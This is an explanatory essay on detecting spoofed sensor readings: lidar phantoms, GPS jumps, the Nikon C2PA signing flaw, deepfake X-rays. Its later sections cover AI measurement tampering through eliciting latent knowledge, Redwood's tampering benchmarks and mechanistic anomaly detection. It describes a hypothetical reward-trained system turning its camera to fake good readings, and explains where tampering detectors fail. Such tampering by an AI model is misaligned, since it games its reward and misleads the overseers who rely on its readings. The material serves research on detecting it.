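Moving the sensor is another active check. The image in a flat mirror stays in one place as a car approaches, like a real object, but it is visible only through the mirror and disappears when the sensor moves a few metres to the side. Some phantoms keep a constant distance from the car, so if a supposedly parked vehicle stays exactly 15 m ahead while the car brakes, something is wrong. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the phantom fixed on the road. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, fixed phantoms fooled the detectors more often than those that moved with the car.

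### Checking against physics

A reading can also be physically impossible. On the night of 29 January 2026, the reported positions of at least seven ships near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach jumped suddenly. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) includes the track of a large container ship whose reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots (185 km/h). No container ship can go that fast, so a simple speed check in the software would have flagged the position. According to the harbour safety committee's minutes, the likely cause was a GPS test, so the interference may not have been an attack.

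Such a limit catches only large errors. If false signals moved a ship's position sideways at half a knot, the speed would look normal, but after two hours the ship would be nearly 2 km from where its display showed it.

Comparing the position with the ship's or car's own motion is a stricter check. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software can use these measurements to calculate how far a vehicle has moved since its last known position. This calculation, called dead reckoning, needs no outside signal. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used dead reckoning to detect lidar spoofing that shifts a vehicle's estimated position. They report that the method detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting error.

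Dead reckoning has its own drift. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of

½ · a · t²

after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 m/s², that is half a metre after 10 seconds but 18 m after a minute. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump, but a patient attacker could stay within the error that the check has to tolerate.

Lidar data offers a further check because a solid object blocks the beam and casts a shadow. If the lidar shows a van 15 m ahead but receives strong echoes from the road directly behind it, the van is probably not solid. At the ford, the operator could compare the rise in the water with the rainfall and with a gauge upstream. These checks fail if the attacker, or a system able to alter its own measurements, can also change what they measure.

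### What a signed photograph proves

The reading also has to reach the model unaltered. A provenance record is a signed record of which device or program produced a file and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for such records. In a camera that supports it, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data.
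2. It writes the hash into a record, along with statements such as the camera model and the time.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which an issuer confirms whose key it is.

Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature and the certificate. heise online's *Photo news* compares the certificates to those behind the lock symbol in a web browser. The lock shows that the connection leads to the site in the address bar, but not that what the site publishes is true.

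Suppose somebody places a screen in front of the ford's camera and displays a photograph of the road on a dry day. The camera photographs the screen and signs the picture. The signature is genuine, and every statement in the record is true, since this camera did take this picture at this time. But the water never affected the light that reached the lens. A signature can reveal changes made to the picture after signing, but it can't show what was in front of the camera. A distance measurement might expose the screen, because a screen is flat and a real road extends into the distance.

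### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025, Nikon released new software that made the Z6III its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which follows the C2PA standard. Nikon aimed the service mainly at news organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. Within about two weeks, a Z6III owner, Adam Horshack, found that the camera could sign pictures it had not taken.

The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures into one. The camera would combine signed and unsigned photographs into a single file and authenticate the result (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). The signed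 image was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, made without photographing a screen.

The Nikon failed to control which data it signed, so its record falsely presented a file from elsewhere as a picture the camera had taken. When a camera photographs a screen, by contrast, the record is true, but people may read too much into it. The cryptography could work perfectly in both cases.

Repairing the damage was difficult. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Nikon later announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate also casts doubt on the genuine photographs signed with it, since nobody can use the signature to tell them from forgeries.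 Revocation works only if the recipient's software checks for it, and some verification sites went on accepting the forged pictures, according to heise online.

### X-rays that nobody took

Without a reliable record, people have to judge a picture by its appearance. A study in *Radiology* tested how well specialists can do this. *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds* (Iversen, 2026) reports that 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Some of the synthetic ones came from ChatGPT-based systems, and others were chest X-rays from RoentGen, an image generator built to produce them.

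On the RoentGen images, individual radiologists correctly told real X-rays from synthetic ones between 62% and 78% of the time, according to Healthcare in Europe. Guessing would give 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better. Commercial AI models scored between 52% and 89%. The researchers noticed that the synthetic X-rays often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. These signs may help with detection for now, but a better generator could remove them.

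AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes another study, published in *Clinical Radiology*, in which radiologists correctly identified 75% of AI-generated medical images and 83.4% of real ones. They recognised 91% of the generated X-rays but only 70% of the generated CT scans. The results probably depend a lot on which generator made the images.

Even those rates would help little in a hospital, where fakes are presumably rare. If one image in 1,000 were fake, radiologists with the accuracy found in the second study would wrongly suspect about 220 real images for every fake they caught. A hospital would do better to have each scanner sign its images and to check the signatures whenever a doctor opens a file. That would expose an image that somebody inserted or altered later, but not a genuine scan of the wrong patient.

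## Can a system trained on measurements be made to report the state behind them?

The ford's model has so far only monitored the water. Suppose the council now buys a system that also controls a sluice gate upstream and the motor that turns the roadside camera. Training rewards the system whenever the camera shows water below the 30 cm mark. During a flood, closing the gate brings the water down nine times out of ten. Pointing the camera at a dry stretch of road earns the reward 99 times out of 100 but leaves the ford as deep as before.

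For an action a, the chance of a reward is

P(good reading | a) = P(good reading and good state | a) + P(good reading and bad state | a)

This comes to 0.90 + 0 = 0.90 for the gate and 0 + 0.99 = 0.99 for the camera. Training favours the action with the higher total, so the system learns to turn the camera, although the council cares only about the first term.

Researchers call this measurement tampering. An outsider has to get access to a sensor before spoofing it, but this system controls the sensor as part of its job. A gauge or a second camera would make tampering harder, but the reward would still depend on readings, and training would favour any action that made all the readings look good.

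### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates its many locks, sensors and other devices as follows:

1. A model called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
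2. People rate the predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the footage. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake therefore gets as good a rating as one that stops the thief.

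Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. It may fail against a sufficiently capable system, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for the missing information inside the predictor. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has swapped the real one for a fake, the predictor must account for the swap somewhere in its calculations. The earlier proof about two worlds with the same pictures doesn't rule this out, because it covered monitors that receive only the pictures. The predictor also receives the actions, so its internal state can differ between a real diamond and a fake even when the predicted footage is identical.

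Latent knowledge is information of this kind, which a model uses internally but doesn't output. To elicit it, developers could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in scenes that people can't judge.

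### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator would look up where the diamond is and answer "in the room" or "outside". The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that.

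| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering that people notice | no | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that people can't notice | no | no | yes |

The training data can include only the first three kinds of scene, because people would label the fourth wrongly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score in training, which gives no reason to prefer either.

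Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong in ways the human simulator reproduces. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator.

### A remedy and its counterexample

One proposed remedy is to have people do the tampering. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool others who watch the footage, and then labels the scene according to what really happened.

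Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9. An observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so training favours the translator.

The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It can give the same answers as the translator on every scene a human operator sets up, but it still relies on what humans understand. If the system later tampers with the camera through a physical effect no human knows about, this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

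Christiano and colleagues construct similar counterexamples to remedies that use AI assistants to extend human understanding. They conclude that better training data isn't enough in the worst case, and that developers also need a way to favour the translator when both reporters fit the data.

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is. They find it plausible that a reporter trained by a simple method would translate, because the predictor already represents what is going on. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

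### Four tests with known answers

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the research organisation Redwood Research present the first experiments designed to exploit the structure of such problems. They built four datasets in which they knew both the measurements and the truth. All four consist of text or computer code, with no real cameras or sensors.

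| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a "diamond" still in a Python list? | Three checks, of shine, hardness and printed contents | Programs built only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Will an AI in a story reach its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Stories in simple language |
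| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Texts with no misleading rewriting instructions |
| Function correctness | Is a short program correct? | Its results on test cases | Programs of at most four lines |

In the trusted examples, every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted examples are harder, and some are fake positives, in which all the measurements indicate a good outcome but the outcome is bad. In a real positive, the outcome is good too. The detector's developer may use the measurements from both sets but doesn't get the true outcomes for the untrusted set.

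The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted ones, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three bad measurements, and 15% have both good and bad measurements.

Roger and colleagues score each detector by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. A detector that only repeats the measurements scores 0.5, because every measurement is positive in both cases.

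### Probes and their scores

The researchers first trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn each model into a tampering detector, mostly by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal features as input.

Their most successful method overall, probing for evidence of tampering, uses the examples with mixed measurements. If the hardness check finds a diamond and the shine check doesn't, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. The probe learns to separate these examples from the trusted ones, in which nobody tampered. The diamond dataset has about 3,000 mixed examples and 5,000 trusted ones. The researchers then apply the probe to cases where all the measurements are good.

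"Dirtiness probing" separates trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look even less like the trusted examples than real ones do. Another method first removes the information about whether the measurements are all good. If n is the direction of length 1 that points from the average features of untrusted examples with a bad measurement to those with only good ones, it replaces the features h with

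h′ = h − (h · n) n

It then uses what is left to train a probe on the trusted examples. A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model to predict each measurement separately and to predict whether all the measurements are good, but leaves some untrusted examples out of the second task.

On the diamond dataset, the evidence probe scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simplified version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, so the mechanism that motivated the full method probably doesn't explain its success.

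With a score of 0.93, a threshold that catches 95% of the fake positives would also reject about a third of the real ones, assuming the individual scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Applied to the 8,000 real and 2,000 fake positives in the diamond dataset, this threshold would leave about 5,400 real ones and 100 fakes. The share of fakes would fall from 20% to under 2%. That reduction could make a large difference to what a system learns from the remaining examples, but it would be much less reassuring if one fake positive could cause a disaster.

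The threshold was fairly easy to set without labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the mixture of scores and chose a threshold meant to miss 5% of the fakes. The two best probes missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

To estimate what was achievable, the researchers also trained a probe on the true outcomes. They contradict themselves about the diamond dataset, where one passage says that four methods came close to this ceiling and another says that none did. The other datasets were clearly harder:

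- On the stories, the evidence probe did best but remained far from the nearly perfect ceiling. Some simple methods scored well below 0.5, which means that they tended to rate fakes above real successes.
- On text properties, the evidence probe beat the simple methods but again fell short of the ceiling.
- On function correctness, no advanced method beat the simplest ones. The language model also predicted the measurements poorly, so its features may have contained little information about the outcome.

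*Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, a post about the same work, describes the evidence probe as likely to be useful in practice but not robust.

Even the diamond result may depend on the dataset. Encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on kinds of action that the training data had left out. But their scores also stayed similar when the researchers replaced the programming keywords with random letters, which suggests that the models relied largely on patterns in the generated programs and little on what they had learned about code. The researchers also created all the tampering themselves, and didn't test the detectors on a system whose training rewards it for avoiding detection.

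### Why tampering might be easier to detect than other hidden facts

Roger and colleagues argue that measurement tampering has a structure that other kinds of latent knowledge may lack, and they point to two differences between real and faked successes.

First, failed tampering can leave evidence. If a system protects the diamond badly, the thief takes it and all the cameras show an empty stand. If the system tries to tamper with two cameras but succeeds with only one, the two show different things. Failures without tampering therefore tend to produce consistently bad readings, while failed tampering can produce a mix of good and bad ones.

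Suppose a system tampers with three sensors and has an independent 80% chance of fooling each one. It fools all three 51% of the time and leaves mixed readings 48% of the time, so the evidence probe has plenty of mixed examples to learn from. With a 99% chance per sensor, only 3% of attempts leave mixed readings, so more successful tampering would give the probe fewer examples. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could add examples of partial tampering, which they can probably produce even if they can't fool every sensor at once.

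The second difference is why the readings agree. When the diamond is there, its presence explains every good reading. When the system has tampered with each sensor separately, the readings agree for another reason, and the predictor may calculate them differently. At the ford, a predictor might normally estimate the depth and then work out what the camera and the gauge will show. If the system has turned the camera and reset the gauge, the predictor can arrive at the same two readings without using the depth. A detector that recognised the usual calculation could flag its absence.

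This is a reasonable argument for trying the narrower problem first, but the researchers call their view "quite speculative". They are unsure whether the idea of evidence from failed tampering is fully coherent, and some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The differences have to exist inside the predictor as well as in the world. In difficult cases, the predictor may use entirely different calculations from those it uses in trusted cases, even when nobody has tampered, and a detector would then flag real successes as tampering.

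The first difference is less clear when an outsider attacks the cameras, because a failed defence would leave mixed readings, just as failed tampering would. A detector that looks for plausible signs of interference might therefore treat a successful defence like successful tampering.

Two of the four datasets also lack the first difference. A program that passes some tests and fails others is usually just wrong, so mixed results are weak evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues think this may explain the poor scores on function correctness and text properties, but they can't tell whether the datasets or the methods caused them.

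The argument also requires measurements that would be reliable if nobody tampered with them. Such measurements exist for the depth of a ford or the output of a power plant. They are much harder to find for the value a piece of research will have in ten years, and Roger and colleagues accept that tampering detection may not help there.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the same team, compares its work with attempts to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The team thinks tampering detection is more likely to be solved than this general problem, but that solving it would be less valuable.

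### Looking for anomalies inside a model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a broader approach, which looks for unusual internal activity without assuming a cause. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one like "Bob". Most of their detectors learned only from easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob questions from a mix of hard Alice and Bob questions.

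With only one name for each character, a detector could succeed by recognising the name. The researchers therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names not used in training. This made detection harder on nearly every task, which suggests that some of the earlier success had come from recognising names.

These AUROCs compare four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
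|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic. But someone who didn't know the answers couldn't have told which detectors were best, so the averages are a fairer guide to what to expect. On Llama, the average was close to chance on all five non-arithmetic tasks.

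Some of these failures can be explained without faulting the detectors. On three of the five tasks, Llama had not properly learned to treat the two characters differently, so there was little for a detector to find. The city populations task had another problem, because the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice questions and always "false" in the hard ones. The sentiment task is the most worrying, because Llama had clearly learned both ways of answering and the detectors still did badly.

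Using many detectors wouldn't have helped much. Across tasks, the main methods based on internal activity had scores that correlated at 0.97 and 0.99, so they succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

The detectors also did about as well when Bob's faulty rule gave the right answer by chance as when it gave a wrong one. They evidently responded to how the model was answering, or to the kind of character in the question, rather than to the error itself. This might be an advantage in detecting tampering, because an operator wants to know that a system has turned the camera even if the ford happens to be shallow.

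Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, but that such methods may suit low-stakes uses. Their models used faulty rules and didn't tamper with measurements, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. Success again depended heavily on the task.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) is more hopeful. It reports strong performance on the tampering task that Roger and colleagues introduced, and calls this a "positive early sign". The method trains several classifiers together and encourages them to disagree confidently on new examples, so that they learn different rules that fit the same training data. This resembles the problem of the two reporters. If two such classifiers disagreed about whether the ford was passable, the council could send somebody to measure the depth with a stick, and that one measurement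 would show which was wrong.
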